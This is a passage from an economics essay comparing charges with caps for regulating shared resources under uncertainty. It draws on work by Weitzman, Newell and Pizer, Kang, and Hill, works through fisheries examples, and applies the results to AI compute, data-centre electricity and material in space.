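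Experience can also make a cap the better choice again. In the example where the threshold could be anywhere up to 200, suppose the taker has used 50 units for a year without a catastrophe. The threshold must be above 50, so another year at 50 is safe, but each unit above 50 adds about $67 of expected harm. The fiftieth unit is worth $60 after good news and $40 after bad news. In both cases the taker should use exactly 50 units, so a cap of 50 gives the ideal result.

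That reasoning requires the harm to show up quickly and the threshold to stay fixed, and both conditions may fail for a dangerous AI capability. Testers may take months to discover the capability, and a better algorithm may produce it with less compute than last year's safe models used. The threshold for dominance also moves, because it depends on how much everyone else holds. But if states can observe one another's holdings, they may know roughly where that threshold is and could set the cap as a fraction of the total.

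A charge can still be risky when the threshold is unknown. In the example, the charge is better on average because the rule-maker accepts roughly a one-in-four chance of losing $10,000. If the loss were $20,000, each unit would add $100 of expected harm, and neither rule would allow any use unless the value turned out to be higher than expected. For a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, a charge that reflected the expected harm could be high enough to amount to a ban.

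### Harms that build up

Some harms depend on a total that builds up over years, such as debris in orbit or carbon dioxide in the air. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, and Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, extended Weitzman's model to such harms. Both pairs, working independently, found that taxes were better than quotas for greenhouse gases.

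The main reason is that one year's emissions are a small part of a large stock. Harm may rise steeply as the stock grows, but the stock hardly changes within a year, so every tonne emitted that year does nearly the same harm. A fixed charge works well in those conditions. However, if a firm emits more than expected in one year, the excess stays in the stock and adds to the harm for many years. Newell and Pizer allow for this by multiplying the slope of harm by two factors. In the notation used here:

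Δ = σ²(b − dPK)/(2b²)

The slope d now measures how fast a year's marginal harm rises with the stock. P is a persistence factor that adds up the effects in later years. K is above 1 if high-value years tend to follow one another, because the excesses accumulate instead of cancelling out. If the stock never decays and the slope of harm stays constant, P = (1 + r)/r, where r is the discount rate, so P is 21 at 5% a year.

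For climate change, Newell and Pizer estimate that b is about 180,000 times d. Their figures imply a P of about 25, so even after the adjustment, the slope of harm would have to be about 7,300 times larger for a quantity limit to do as well as a price over one year. Over 40 years, it would have to be 360 times larger. For a ten-year policy, they calculate that prices produce nearly five times the expected net benefits of quantity limits.

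Hoel and Karp show that the result also depends on how often the rule-maker and the firms can change their decisions. The gain from letting firms respond to a shock is proportional to the interval between decisions, while the expected harm from an unpredictable stock is proportional to the square of that interval. Shorter intervals therefore favour taxes, although the difference between the two policies also shrinks. Higher discount rates and faster decay of the stock favour taxes as well, because they make later harm matter less. For greenhouse gases, taxes would still be better if the true slope of damage were a thousand times the estimate with yearly decisions, or a hundred times the estimate with decisions every ten years.

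The argument is weaker when the existing stock is small. Newell and Pizer find that prices are generally better if the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%, except when the stock is less than 20 times the yearly flow. Orbital data centres would fall well within that exception. SpaceX's licence for a million satellites by 2040 implies an average of about 70,000 a year, several times the number now in orbit. One year's launches could therefore greatly change the harm from the next satellite.

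Newell and Pizer also consider a stock that becomes much more harmful beyond some threshold. If the threshold is far off, prices may still be best for now, with a switch to quantity controls later. If it is close, they recommend quantity controls immediately.

### When a discovery lasts

Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, agree that the slope of climate damage is very small compared with the slope of abatement costs, but they dispute that taxes must therefore be better. Their objection concerns lasting discoveries, such as a cheaper way to avoid emissions. Such a discovery lowers the marginal value of emitting this year and in later years, so future emissions fall. The future stock is then smaller, which also lowers the marginal harm that a tonne emitted today will do over its lifetime.

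A discovery that makes taking a resource more valuable has the opposite effect. A lasting fall in launch costs, for example, makes a satellite more profitable today and leads to more launches later. Today's satellite, or its debris, will then share its orbit with more satellites and do more harm.

Let φ be the change in marginal harm for each $1 change in marginal value. Karp and Traeger find that a charge is better only if:

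d/b < 1 − 2φ

This is the covariance formula with the harm shock equal to φ times the value shock. If φ is above one half, the cap is better even when marginal harm is flat.

Slow adoption strengthens the effect. If firms adopt only part of an invention now and the rest later, current value changes a little while future emissions change a lot, so φ is higher. Karp and Traeger show that a quota achieves the ideal result at one particular speed of adoption. In their baseline climate calculation, taxes are better only if firms adopt more than 30% of an innovation within a five-year policy period. They estimate from green patents and carbon emissions that firms adopt about 30%, so taxes and quotas perform nearly equally well in the baseline. When they discount the future at 0.5% a year instead of 1.5%, quotas are better in all four of their scenarios.

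The reply holds only if both the discovery and the harm last. Hoel and Karp's model excludes the effect by assuming that each period's shock is unrelated to the previous one. That assumption fits a temporary rush for computing capacity better than it fits a new algorithm, which remains available once found. The effect is also absent where the harm doesn't accumulate, as when a data centre strains the grid on one hot afternoon.

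### When discoveries make taking more harmful

In Karp and Traeger's model, the link between value and harm comes from the growth of the stock. Stavins studied links that arise for any reason. In one example, as Karp and Traeger recount it, a sunny day increases ozone formation and so makes ozone more expensive to control. If people also spend more time outdoors, they breathe in more ozone, and each unit does more harm. Stavins concludes that, with plausible numbers, a correlation can change the usual recommendation from a price to a quantity. The opposite change seems less likely.

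An AI's discoveries would create the strongest correlation where others want the same resource for the same purpose. Suppose an AI finds a way to make better chips from the metal in an asteroid. The discovery makes the metal more valuable to the AI, but it adds just as much value for anyone else who could use the method, and they lose that value when the AI takes the metal. Marginal value and marginal harm rise by the same amount, so φ = 1 and the best quantity for the AI to take doesn't change. A cap gives the ideal result, while a charge lets the AI take more than that quantity. This is true even if only the AI knows the method, as long as others would eventually have learned to use it. If only the AI could ever use it, φ is lower and the case for a charge is stronger.

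New AI capabilities can also raise value and harm together. If a model learns enough chemistry to design medicines, each unit of compute that runs it becomes more valuable, but also more dangerous, because the same knowledge may help someone design a poison.

A more efficient algorithm makes each unit of compute more dangerous, because developers need less compute to reach a dangerous capability. But it raises the marginal value of compute only if demand for tokens is elastic. If demand is inelastic, as *State of AI* finds for the market as a whole, the marginal value of compute falls while its marginal harm rises. This negative correlation favours a charge, because developers facing a charge use less compute as it becomes more dangerous. Efficiency gains can therefore favour a charge even if another kind of AI progress favours a cap on compute.

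The table applies this reasoning to three resources. Its entries are judgements, and only the demand for compute has even indirect measurements behind it.

| Resource | Slope of value | Slope of harm | Correlation | Confidence | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Gentle for one developer, steeper for the industry | Gentle if the dangerous level could be anywhere in a wide range, very steep near a known one | Positive for new capabilities, possibly negative for efficiency gains | Low | Cap near a known danger level, otherwise unclear |
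| Data-centre electricity | Steep at first, gentler once companies have time to build | Gentle when there is spare capacity, steep in a shortage | Weak if the other users are households, positive if they are AI companies | Moderate | Charge in normal conditions, cap in a shortage |
| Material in space | Nearly flat for a taker with unlimited uses, steeper while launches are scarce | Mostly unknown, but steep near the point where one party becomes dominant | Strongly positive if others could use the material in the same way | Low for the slopes, moderate for the correlation | Cap |

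## Comparing the worst outcomes when values are poorly known

A rule-maker with little confidence in either slope may care more about avoiding the worst failures than about which rule is best on average. A charge can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than a cap can. Weitzman therefore expected planners who don't know the slopes to choose quantities in many cases, because they are "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes."

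A charge that is probably better than a cap can still be worse on average if there is a small chance that the marginal value line is nearly flat. In the gentle-harm example (d = 0.25), the best cap is 64 units and the best charge is $36. Suppose the value shocks are now only +5 or −5. The rule-maker knows that the 64th unit is worth $36 on average. It believes that the slope of marginal value is 1 but can't exclude a slope of 0.1. If the slope is 1, the charge does better than the cap by about $9. If the slope is 0.1, the charge does worse by about $188, because a $5 shock moves the quantity by 50 units instead of 5. The charge is worse on average if the chance of the flatter slope is above 1 in 21 (just under 5%).

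Weitzman's formula for an uncertain response gives the same answer. The gain from letting the taker respond is proportional to the size of the response, so uncertainty doesn't change the average gain. But the extra harm is proportional to the square of the response, so uncertainty raises the average harm. The charge is therefore better only if b is greater than d(1 + s²), where s² is again the relative variance of the response. When the chance of the flatter slope is exactly 1 in 21, b is 0.7, d is 0.25 and s² is 1.8, so d(1 + s²) is also 0.7 and the two rules tie.

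### Three ways to measure failure

Weitzman's formula still averages over good and bad outcomes. A rule-maker could instead compare worst-case welfare, the welfare a rule guarantees under the least favourable facts consistent with what is known. A rule-maker could also compare the most welfare each rule could lose relative to the ideal quantity. The table applies all three measures to the gentle-harm example, with the original shocks of +10 or −10 and a slope the rule-maker knows to be 1.

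| Rule | Expected welfare | Worst-case welfare | Largest loss from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of $36 | $2,597.50 | $1,957.50 | $2.50 |
| Charge of $34 | $2,595 | $1,960 | $10 |
| Cap of 64 | $2,560 | $1,920 | $40 |
| Cap of 56 | $2,520 | $1,960 | $160 |

The worst case is a low value, because the resource then offers less to gain. A rule-maker who cares only about that case can choose a cap of 56 units or a charge of $34. If the value turns out to be low, both rules lead the taker to use 56 units, which is the ideal quantity, so no rule can guarantee welfare above $1,960. If the value turns out to be high, the charge lets the taker expand to 76 units, while the cap holds it at 56 and forgoes $150. The two rules have the same worst-case welfare, but the other measures favour the charge.

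Steep harm (d = 3) breaks the tie narrowly in favor of the cap. A cap of 17.5 units guarantees $612.50. A charge can guarantee at most about $611, when set at about $73. Higher charges do worse after bad news, and lower ones do worse after good news because the taker then expands too far. Although the guarantees are less than $2 apart, expected welfare is $787.50 under that cap and about $611 under that charge.

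Stranlund and Ben-Haim (2007), in *Price-based vs. quantity-based environmental regulation under Knightian uncertainty*, compare a tax with a quantity limit when no one can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes ("Knightian" uncertainty). They measure the loss under each rule relative to the ideal outcome. They choose a loss that the regulator is willing to accept, then ask how wrong its estimates could be before the loss exceeded that amount. A rule that tolerates larger errors is more robust. In their numerical example, the marginal cost line for reducing pollution is twice as steep as the marginal benefit line. If the acceptable loss is 100, the tax tolerates errors of up to 20.4% in the estimated heights of the two lines, and the quantity limit tolerates up to 17.5%.

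Stranlund and Ben-Haim find that the tax is more robust when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the quantity limit is more robust in the opposite case. This is the same comparison of slopes that Weitzman makes, but without probabilities. So a fear of bad outcomes doesn't automatically favour a cap. However, Stranlund and Ben-Haim assume that the regulator knows the slopes of both lines and is unsure only about their heights.

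### When the slope of value is unknown too

In the gentle-harm example, suppose the rule-maker knows only that marginal value never rises and lies somewhere between 90 − q and 110 − q. Under a charge of $34, the taker's marginal value might follow the lower line for 56 units and then stay a fraction of a cent above $34 for the next 20. The taker would use all 20, although the harm per unit rises from $34 to $39 over that range, and welfare would fall to $1,910. Raising the charge to $36 increases the guaranteed welfare to $1,957.50, still slightly below the $1,960 guaranteed by the cap.

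The difference is much larger if the flat stretch could be longer. If 200 units were each worth just over $36, a taker facing that charge would use 254 units, and the harm to others would exceed the taker's gain by about $2,540. A cap of 56 units would still guarantee a net gain of $1,960.

*Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) proves a general version of this result for carbon emissions. Hill replaces Weitzman's single probability distribution with a set of distributions consistent with the science, and judges each policy by its highest expected cost across the set. If the science only sets bounds on the cost of reducing emissions and on its slope, the best permit policy always does at least as well as the best tax. This is because the cost curve that is worst for the permits is also possible under the tax. The tax can at best match the permits on that curve, and other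 possible curves can only raise its worst-case cost.

Permits are strictly better if the slope of marginal cost could be arbitrarily close to zero. Hill also gives a condition for cases where the slope has a known minimum. For a taker whose use could vary under the charge, it becomes:

d > (m × w)/(w − m)

Here w is the slope of the worst-case value line and m is the smallest slope that the rule-maker considers possible. In the gentle-harm example, w = 1 and d = 0.25, so the cap has the strictly better guarantee if m is below 0.2. This condition is sufficient, so the cap may also have the better guarantee when m is 0.2 or higher.

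To find out what scientists know about the slope for carbon, Hill contacted 14 lead authors of the relevant chapter of the latest report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Five replied. The lead author of the section on these costs did not believe there were any established results on the slope. The slope for compute is similarly uncertain, because data on token purchases suggest that total demand is inelastic but don't set a reliable minimum for the slope of marginal value.

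Studies that average over outcomes can reach the opposite conclusion. *Price versus Quantities versus Indexed Quantities* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) applied a model in Weitzman's tradition to China, the United States, Europe, India, Russia, Brazil and Japan, and found that a carbon tax was better than a cap in all seven. Hill's framework allows for both results. If most of the uncertainty has known odds, the choice depends on the comparison of slopes, which usually favours carbon taxes, but permits do better if most of it concerns the odds themselves. The result also depends on how much the policymaker dislikes unknown odds. Hill finds that without such aversion, neither policy is systematically better.

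### When nobody knows who does the harm

Kang considers a regulator with good information about value but not about harm. It knows how strongly different users want the resource and the average harm per unit across users, but not which users do the most harm. It can set any pricing schedule, including one with rising rates, as long as each user's payment depends only on that user's own consumption. Kang looks for the schedule with the highest worst-case welfare.

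In a simple example, two kinds of user are equally common. The heavy user's marginal value is 100 − q and the light user's is 20 − q, where q is the number of units that user takes. Harm per unit averages $10 across the two, so if one does $20 of harm per unit, the other does none. With a charge of $10 per unit, the heavy user takes 90 units and the light user takes 10. With a ceiling of 80 units on each user, they take 80 and 20. Total use is 100 units either way, but the table shows that welfare per user depends on who does the harm.

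| Harm per unit from the heavy user | Harm per unit from the light user | Charge of $10 | Ceiling of 80 | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $1,650 | $1,700 | $1,600 |
| $15 | $5 | $1,850 | $1,850 | $1,800 |
| $10 | $10 | $2,050 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $0 | $20 | $2,450 | $2,300 | $2,400 |

When both users face the same schedule, the one who values the resource more will take at least as much. In the worst case, therefore, all the harm comes from the heavy user's consumption. Ideally, the heavy user would then stop at 80 units, where another unit is worth $20, and the light user would take all 20 units it wants. The ceiling produces this result, so no pricing schedule can guarantee more than $1,700. The charge makes the light user give up 10 harmless units and lets the heavy user take 10 units that do more harm than they are worth.

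Kang's general model has many kinds of user, and all the harm could come from a tiny group of the heaviest users. Total harm in the worst case is then the average harm per unit, times the largest amount that anyone takes, times the number of users. Reducing a lighter user's consumption doesn't lower that total, so the best rule sets a ceiling and leaves everyone below it alone. At the best ceiling, the average harm per unit equals the average value of another unit across the whole population, counting users the ceiling doesn't restrain as zero. In the example, another unit would be worth $20 to the heavy user and the light user counts as zero, so the average is $10.

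A regulator that knows an upper limit on harm per unit may not need an absolute ceiling. Kang shows this for goods that benefit others, where the best policy is a subsidy with two rates. The equivalent for a harmful good is a low charge up to some quantity and a higher charge beyond it. In the example, harm can't exceed $20 per unit, so charging nothing for the first 50 units and $20 for each further unit would do as well as the ceiling.

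If the regulator knows that heavier users tend to do less harm per unit, the best rule is instead a uniform charge equal to the average harm per unit, because the worst remaining possibility is that all users do the same harm. In the example, the $10 charge guarantees $2,050, while the best ceiling, now 90 units, guarantees $2,025. The regulator can set this charge without knowing how much users value the resource. If heavier users tend to do more harm per unit, the ceiling remains the best choice.

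Large users of AI resources could do more or less harm per unit than small ones. The developer with the most compute might be the first to reach a dangerous capability, which would make its compute use more harmful per unit and favour a ceiling. A large data centre that can pause its work during a power shortage might do less harm per unit of electricity than many small ones that can't, which would favour a charge.

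Kang's argument for a ceiling doesn't extend to a total cap with tradable permits in this setting, because trading moves permits to the users who value them most, and in the worst case those are the users who do the harm. If the rule-maker issued 100 permits in the example, they would trade at $10, and the users would end up with 90 and 10 units, as under the charge. The guarantee would fall back to $1,650.

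### The same argument with a single taker

In a supplement, Kang applies the argument to a regulator facing one industry, as in Weitzman's basic model. The regulator knows the distribution of shocks to the cost of reducing pollution, but knows only the average benefit of reducing it, and doesn't know whether cost and benefit move together. Kang also assumes that each unit of reduction has the same benefit, so marginal harm is flat (d = 0). The policy with the highest worst-case welfare is a fixed quantity, even though the regulator could choose any payment schedule. Under Weitzman's formula, by contrast, flat marginal harm is the best possible case for a charge when shocks are independent.

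Suppose marginal value is 100 + u − q, where u is +10 or −10, and marginal harm averages $20. A cap of 80 gives expected welfare of $3,200 however harm and value are correlated, because the quantity never changes. A charge of $20 leads to 90 units when u is +10 and 70 when u is −10. If harm is independent of value, the charge gives expected welfare of $3,250. If each unit does $40 of harm when u is +10 and none when u is −10, the charge gives only $3,050. Choosing the charge over the cap therefore risks losing $150 in expected welfare for the chance of gaining $50.

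This is the covariance problem in Weitzman's formula, but with the least favourable covariance instead of an estimate. The charge becomes the best choice again if the regulator knows that harm tends to be low when the resource is valuable.

Kang warns that the result describes what a regulator with little information would choose if it wanted the highest possible guarantee, but doesn't show that regulators should want this. Kang also assumes that the regulator knows more about costs than about benefits, because environmental damage and health effects are usually harder to measure than the cost of equipment. For a new AI system, the value of a resource may be as hard to estimate as the harm from using it, in which case Hill's model is the closer match.

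### Why a procurement model gives a tie

*Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) also compares price and quantity rules by their worst cases, but finds that the best rules of each kind do equally well. In its model, a government or firm buys from a monopoly supplier that knows its own cost per unit. An expert designs the contract using a best guess about costs and demand. The authority that must approve the contract doesn't trust that guess, and accepts only contracts with the best possible worst-case outcome.

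The worst case for the buyer is the lowest plausible demand combined with the highest plausible cost. Suppose that in this case buyers would pay 100 − q dollars for the last of q units and each unit costs $60 to make. The best outcome is then 40 units, which are worth $800 more than they cost. The authority can guarantee this $800 either by ordering 40 units or by setting a price of $60, at which buyers will want 40.

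The expert then uses the best guess to choose among the contracts that pass this test. A price rule lets purchases rise and fall with demand, so it does better when demand is very uncertain. A quantity rule does better when the expert wants a large markup, or a price well above cost. The markup is meant to reduce purchases from suppliers that report high costs, which gives low-cost suppliers less reason to exaggerate their costs. Under a price rule, setting a price above the highest plausible cost lowers the guarantee, so purchases from high-cost suppliers may be too large.

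Kang reaches a different result from Mishra and colleagues mainly because their worst cases differ in kind. The worst case for Mishra and colleagues is a single combination of demand and cost. Once demand and cost are fixed, setting a price or setting a quantity can produce the same outcome, as they do under full information. In Kang's main model, the average harm is fixed and the worst case is a pattern of harm across many users. A charge and a ceiling divide use among those users differently, so the same pattern does more damage under one than the other.

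The two models also make different assumptions about information and objectives. Kang's regulator knows the distribution of users' preferences, while the authority in the procurement model doesn't trust any estimate of how likely each cost is. Kang includes harm to outsiders and treats payments as transfers that cancel out. The procurement model leaves out such harm and counts the supplier's profit as a loss to the buyer.

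In the gentle-harm example, the tie between the cap of 56 and the charge of $34 resembles the procurement result because both rules suit one particular bad state. A best guess would break the tie in favour of the charge, which has $75 more expected welfare. Kang's result is a better guide when many takers share a resource and the rule-maker doesn't know which of them do the damage.

### How far the case for caps holds

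A cap usually has a better worst case than a charge if the rule-maker can't rule out a long flat stretch of value or a concentration of harm among the heaviest users. But this depends on where the cap is set, because a cap above the amount the taker wants has no effect. SpaceX's licence for a million satellites might turn out to be such a cap. In the steep-harm example, a cap of 150 would let the taker use all 100 units it wants and do $12,000 more harm than good.

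A cap that is too low can lose most of a resource's value. Suppose the rule-maker expects marginal value to be 100 − q, but an advance in AI makes it 1,000 − q. With gentle harm, the ideal quantity is now 784 units, which would give welfare of about $384,000. The old cap of 64 units yields about $60,000, or 16% of that. The old charge of $36 lets the taker expand to 964 units, which is too many, but still yields about $364,000, or 95%.

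With steep harm, the same surprise makes the charge much worse than the cap. The old cap of 20 units again wastes most of the opportunity, achieving about $19,000 of a possible welfare of about $120,000. The old charge of $80 leads to 920 units and a net loss of about $791,000, so society would have been far better off if the taker had used nothing. The main reason to regard a cap as safer is that it limits how much the taker can use, however valuable the resource becomes. The gains forgone under a cap can still be serious, for example if the extra compute would have helped to develop a medicine. A rule-maker can reduce that danger by selling extra permits once their price reaches a set ceiling.

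A fixed quantity isn't always safer for the resource itself. If a fish stock is much smaller than the regulator thinks, a catch quota can be more dangerous than a fee.

Tradable permits have another disadvantage that Weitzman's comparison leaves out. When firms decide how much to invest, they know what each unit will cost them under a tax but have to forecast the price under a permit system. Aldy and Armitage, in *The Welfare Implications of Carbon Price Certainty*, add firms' forecasting errors to Weitzman's framework. They find that these errors strengthen the case for a price, and more so as the variance of the errors grows.

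Judging rules by their worst-case welfare can also lead a rule-maker to ignore very likely gains. In the example with heavy and light users, the ceiling is better than the charge only if the heavy user does more than $15 of harm per unit. If every division of the harm between the two users is equally likely, the charge gives $50 more welfare per user on average. When the harm is uniform, the ceiling is no better than having no rule. A rule-maker who chooses the ceiling anyway gives up average welfare to protect against the bad case, and whether that is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the bad case is.

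A focus on the worst case does not always lead to a stricter rule either. When each user takes either one unit or nothing, the only candidates for a harmful good under Kang's reasoning are a ban and no rule. Suppose ten firms each want one site. The site is worth $100 to one firm and $5 to each of the others, and the ten projects together would do $100 of harm. With no rule, all ten go ahead and welfare is $45. A $10 charge would stop the nine low-value projects. Welfare would then rise to $90 if harm were evenly spread, but it would be zero if the remaining project did all the harm. A ban would also give zero. The rule-maker with the strongest concern for the worst case would therefore choose no rule.

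## Setting a rule when the size of the stock is unknown

When the size of a stock is unknown, a cap on how much can be taken does not guarantee how much will be left. Economists have studied this problem most closely in fisheries. A catch of 50 tonnes is moderate for a stock of 140 tonnes but nearly wipes out a stock of 60, and a regulator who sets the quota before the season may not know which size the stock is.

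### Why a fee can protect the stock

*Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks* (Weitzman, 2002) compares a fee on each fish landed with a quota on the total catch. In the model, the stock at the start of a season depends on how many fish the boats left the previous season and on chance events such as the weather. The regulator sets the fee or the quota knowing only the odds of each stock size. The boats then see how many fish there are and decide how much to catch.

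Weitzman also assumes that fish become more expensive to catch as they become scarce, and that the profit on the next fish depends only on how many remain. Hansen, Jensen and Russell (2006), in *Prices versus Quantities*, explain why a fee then works so well. Boats keep fishing until the profit on the next fish falls to the fee, which happens at the same remaining stock whether the season began with many fish or few. The best stock to leave is also the same in every season, because both the profit on the next fish and the future value of leaving it depend only on how many remain. The right fee therefore gives the result that a perfectly informed regulator would choose. A quota fixes the catch instead, so any error in estimating the initial stock changes the remaining stock by the same amount.

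Suppose the stock is equally likely to be 60 or 140 units. When x units remain, taking the next one earns a profit of x dollars, and leaving it is worth 100 − x dollars to future seasons. These are equal at x = 50, so 50 units should remain whichever size the stock is. A fee of $50 per unit achieves this. The best quota is also 50 units, since the stock averages 100.

| Stock at the start | Taken under the fee | Left under the fee | Taken under the quota | Left under the quota | Loss under the quota |
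|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 | $1,600 |
| 140 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 90 | $1,600 |

If the stock is small, the quota lets the taker remove 40 units too many. Those units earn $1,200 in profit but would have been worth $2,800 in the water, a loss of $1,600. If the stock is large, the quota leaves 40 units too many in the water, where they are worth $1,200 but would have earned $2,800 in profit if caught, so the loss is again $1,600. The losses are equal only because the lines are straight. A real stock of 10 might be too small to recover, which would make catching too much far worse than catching too little.

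The covariance formula from Weitzman's earlier framework gives the same answer. At any given catch, a stock 40 units larger than expected raises marginal value by $40, because fish are easier to find, and lowers marginal harm by $40, because more fish remain. Their covariance is −1,600. Both slopes are 1, so the slope term is zero and Δ = 1,600. More generally, if profit falls by b dollars for each unit removed and the value of leaving a unit rises by d dollars, Δ is (b + d)/2 times the variance of the stock, which is positive whichever slope is steeper.

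Jaeger (2001), in *Comment on “Landing Fees versus Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks”*, accepted the result for Weitzman's model but thought it had little to do with "prices vs. quantities" in the classic sense. He rejected Weitzman's appeal to the power of prices to coordinate scattered decisions, because the model has no differing decisions to coordinate. Both points seem right. The fee does better in the model because it leaves the size of the catch to someone who can see the stock.

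### When prices or costs are uncertain too

The fee loses some of this advantage if the boats' profits change for reasons unrelated to the stock. Suppose the regulator knows that the stock is 100 but doesn't know the price of fish. If the price rises by $20, a taker facing the $50 fee continues until 30 units remain. If it falls by $20, the taker stops when 70 remain. The quota leaves 50 in both cases.

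The best stock to leave depends on how long the price change lasts. If it is permanent, the fish left in the water also gain or lose $20 of value, so the best stock is still 50 and the quota is exactly right. If the price returns to normal next season, the best stock is 40 after a rise and 60 after a fall, and both rules miss it by 10.

When the stock and a lasting price change are both uncertain, the fee misses by one unit for each dollar of error about the price, while the quota misses by one unit for each unit of error about the stock. With the stock at 60 or 140, the fee is better if the price is within $40 of what the regulator expected. If surveys narrowed the estimate of the stock to between 90 and 110, a price error of more than $10 would make the quota better.

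In *Landing Fees Versus Fish Quotas*, Hannesson and Kennedy compared annual profit under each rule in simulations of a fish population with partly random growth, and found a similar division. Fees did better when the regulator's stock estimates were imprecise, as Weitzman had found, but quotas could do better when the price of fish or their availability to the boats was uncertain. Availability matters for the same reason as price. If the fish gather where boats can easily reach them, catching them stays cheap even when few are left, and the fee no longer stops the boats in time.

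Weitzman thought that uncertainty about the stock would often matter more than economic uncertainty. According to Hansen and colleagues, he also speculated that even where economic uncertainty was greater, quotas would be better only if costs did not depend on the size of the stock.

### When the last unit is as cheap as the first

Suppose each unit removed lowers the profit on the next by only 10 cents, instead of the $1 in the example, so profit is 45 + 0.1x dollars when x units are left. A $50 fee still leaves 50 units if the regulator's estimates are correct. But if the price turns out $5 higher, even the last unit is worth taking, and if it turns out $5 lower, the taker stops with 100 left. If profit doesn't fall at all, the taker takes everything or nothing, as happens under any charge when marginal value is flat, so no fee can make it stop with 50 left. A quota of 50 would at least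 leave 10 or 90 units, depending on the size of the stock.

Jensen and Vestergaard divide fisheries into three types by how the cost of a catch depends on the stock. Two are schooling fisheries, for fish such as herring that swim in schools. In the simpler of these, the cost does not depend on the stock. In the other, schools are harder to find when fish are scarce, but once a boat has found one, each additional fish costs the same to catch whatever the size of the stock. The third type is a search fishery, for fish such as cod that are spread over a wide area, and there each additional fish costs more to catch as the stock shrinks.

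Jensen and Vestergaard set aside uncertainty about the stock and ask whether Weitzman's 1974 formula applies when the regulator is unsure of the fishers' costs. Their model describes a fishery in long-run balance, where the yearly catch equals the natural growth of the stock. They conclude that the formula holds for both kinds of schooling fishery, though the second kind needs an extra term because boats search less if one rule leaves more fish in the sea. For a search fishery, the expression is too complicated for them to tell which rule is better.

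They also conclude that a tax is better for a simple schooling fishery if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. They were therefore surprised that about 55 fisheries used individual quotas and none used taxes. They acknowledge some practical reasons for this: quotas let fishers keep the profits, and in many societies it is hard to change a tax every year as the stock changes.

Hansen (2008), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, disputes the conclusion about taxes and finds that quotas are always better for a simple schooling fishery. The disagreement arises from how fish populations grow, which is fastest at some intermediate stock size. Suppose growth peaks at 50 units a year. If costs do not depend on the stock and future profits count as much as present ones, the best plan is to catch 50 every year, provided the fiftieth unit is worth more than it costs to catch.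 A quota of 50 achieves this whatever the fishers' costs are. Under a tax, the catch depends on those costs, and in the long run it can fall below 50 but not exceed it, because the stock can't sustain more. Jensen and Vestergaard had assumed that the average catch under the tax would equal the quota, which is impossible if the quota is at the maximum.

There are therefore two reasons to prefer a quota for schooling fisheries. If costs are uncertain, a tax makes the long-run catch too low on average, and if the stock is uncertain, the boats' costs give them no reason to stop when few fish remain. Costs probably rise eventually as the stock shrinks. Jensen and Vestergaard note that landings typically stay the same over a range of stock sizes and change only once the stock is very low, but by then it may be too late for a fee to work.

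Search fisheries can also depart from Weitzman's assumptions, because costs may rise with the season's catch as well as with scarcity, for example if crews have to work overtime. Suppose each unit added to the catch raises the cost of the next by another $1, with profit at the planned catch of 50 unchanged. Large catches are now best spread over several seasons, so the ideal is to leave about 37 units from a stock of 60 and 63 from a stock of 140. The $50 fee is no longer perfect, but it leaves 30 or 70, which is much closer to the ideal than the 10 or 90 that the quota still leaves.

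Hansen and Jensen (2013), in *Prices versus Quantities*, show that Weitzman's result does not hold for all search fisheries. They later found that the choice between prices and quantities depends on whether costs respond more strongly to the stock or to the catch. *Harvest Rules When Price Depends On Quantity*, a study of Norwegian herring, notes that the case for leaving the same stock every year is also weaker when the price of fish falls as the catch grows.

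### How much the choice matters in practice

Fishers may not know the size of the stock much better than the regulator does. They learn from each trip, but catches vary so much by chance that Hansen and colleagues doubt how much fishers learn this way. The regulator may start the season with a better estimate, since it can collect and analyse data from the whole fishery.

Estimates for one Danish cod fishery suggest that a fee gains little over quotas. Jensen and Hansen (2022), in *Are Taxes Preferred over Strong User Rights for Fisheries?*, simulated the fishery in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden, and found that taxes gave about 2.8% more welfare than tradable quotas. The gain fell to 1.6% if the regulator adjusted its rule to the previous season's stock. When they raised and lowered each parameter by half, the gain was large in only one case, about 12% when the sea could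 support half as many fish. Growth estimates from ten other studies also implied small gains, though Jensen and Hansen had to assume that costs in those fisheries behaved as they did in the Kattegat.

Based on the illustration, we would expect a small gain for a well-surveyed stock, because the loss under a quota grows with the square of the error in the stock estimate. If the stock is 60 or 140, the quota loses about 19% of total welfare, which includes the value of the fish left in the water. If the stock is 90 or 110, the loss is about 1.3%. We can therefore learn little from the fishery evidence about resources whose estimated quantity could be wrong by a factor of two.

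Illegal fishing adds another unknown. Hansen and colleagues collected estimates for five fisheries in which illegal landings made up between 11% and 22% of the total, with wide margins of error. Under a quota, boats land their legal allowance and then continue illegally until the expected penalty outweighs the profit, so a regulator who misjudges their fear of punishment also misjudges the total catch. Under a fee, boats land fish illegally only while the expected penalty is below the fee. They land the rest legally and stop when the profit on the next fish equals the fee, so fear of punishment affects how much of the catch they declare but not its size.

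Montero found, by contrast, that imperfect enforcement favours a cap, but that result concerns uncertainty about the value and harm curves. Here the regulator knows the curves and is unsure only how fishers perceive the penalty. The argument for the fee also requires boats to land at least some fish legally. If the expected penalty never reached the fee, fishers would declare nothing and the fee would not affect the catch.

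The evidence on how much uncertainty about the stock matters is mixed. In their 2013 simulation of the Kattegat fishery, Hansen and Jensen found that removing uncertainty about compliance could be worth up to 5% of gross profit, while removing it about the stock was worth almost nothing. In the 2022 simulation, nearly all of the gain from taxes came from uncertainty about the stock, and compliance alone accounted for only 0.15%.

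### Applying the lesson to other resources

For any unowned resource of uncertain size, a rule-maker can ask whether taking costs more as the stock falls and whether anyone can observe what remains. If costs rise steeply and only the taker can tell how much is left, a fee works better. If the rule-maker can measure the stock while taking continues, it can instead order everyone to stop when 50 units remain, even if the last unit costs the same to take as the first. Hansen and Jensen's 2013 simulation is consistent with this, since tradable quotas captured most of the gain from a fee if the regulator could measure stocks accurately.

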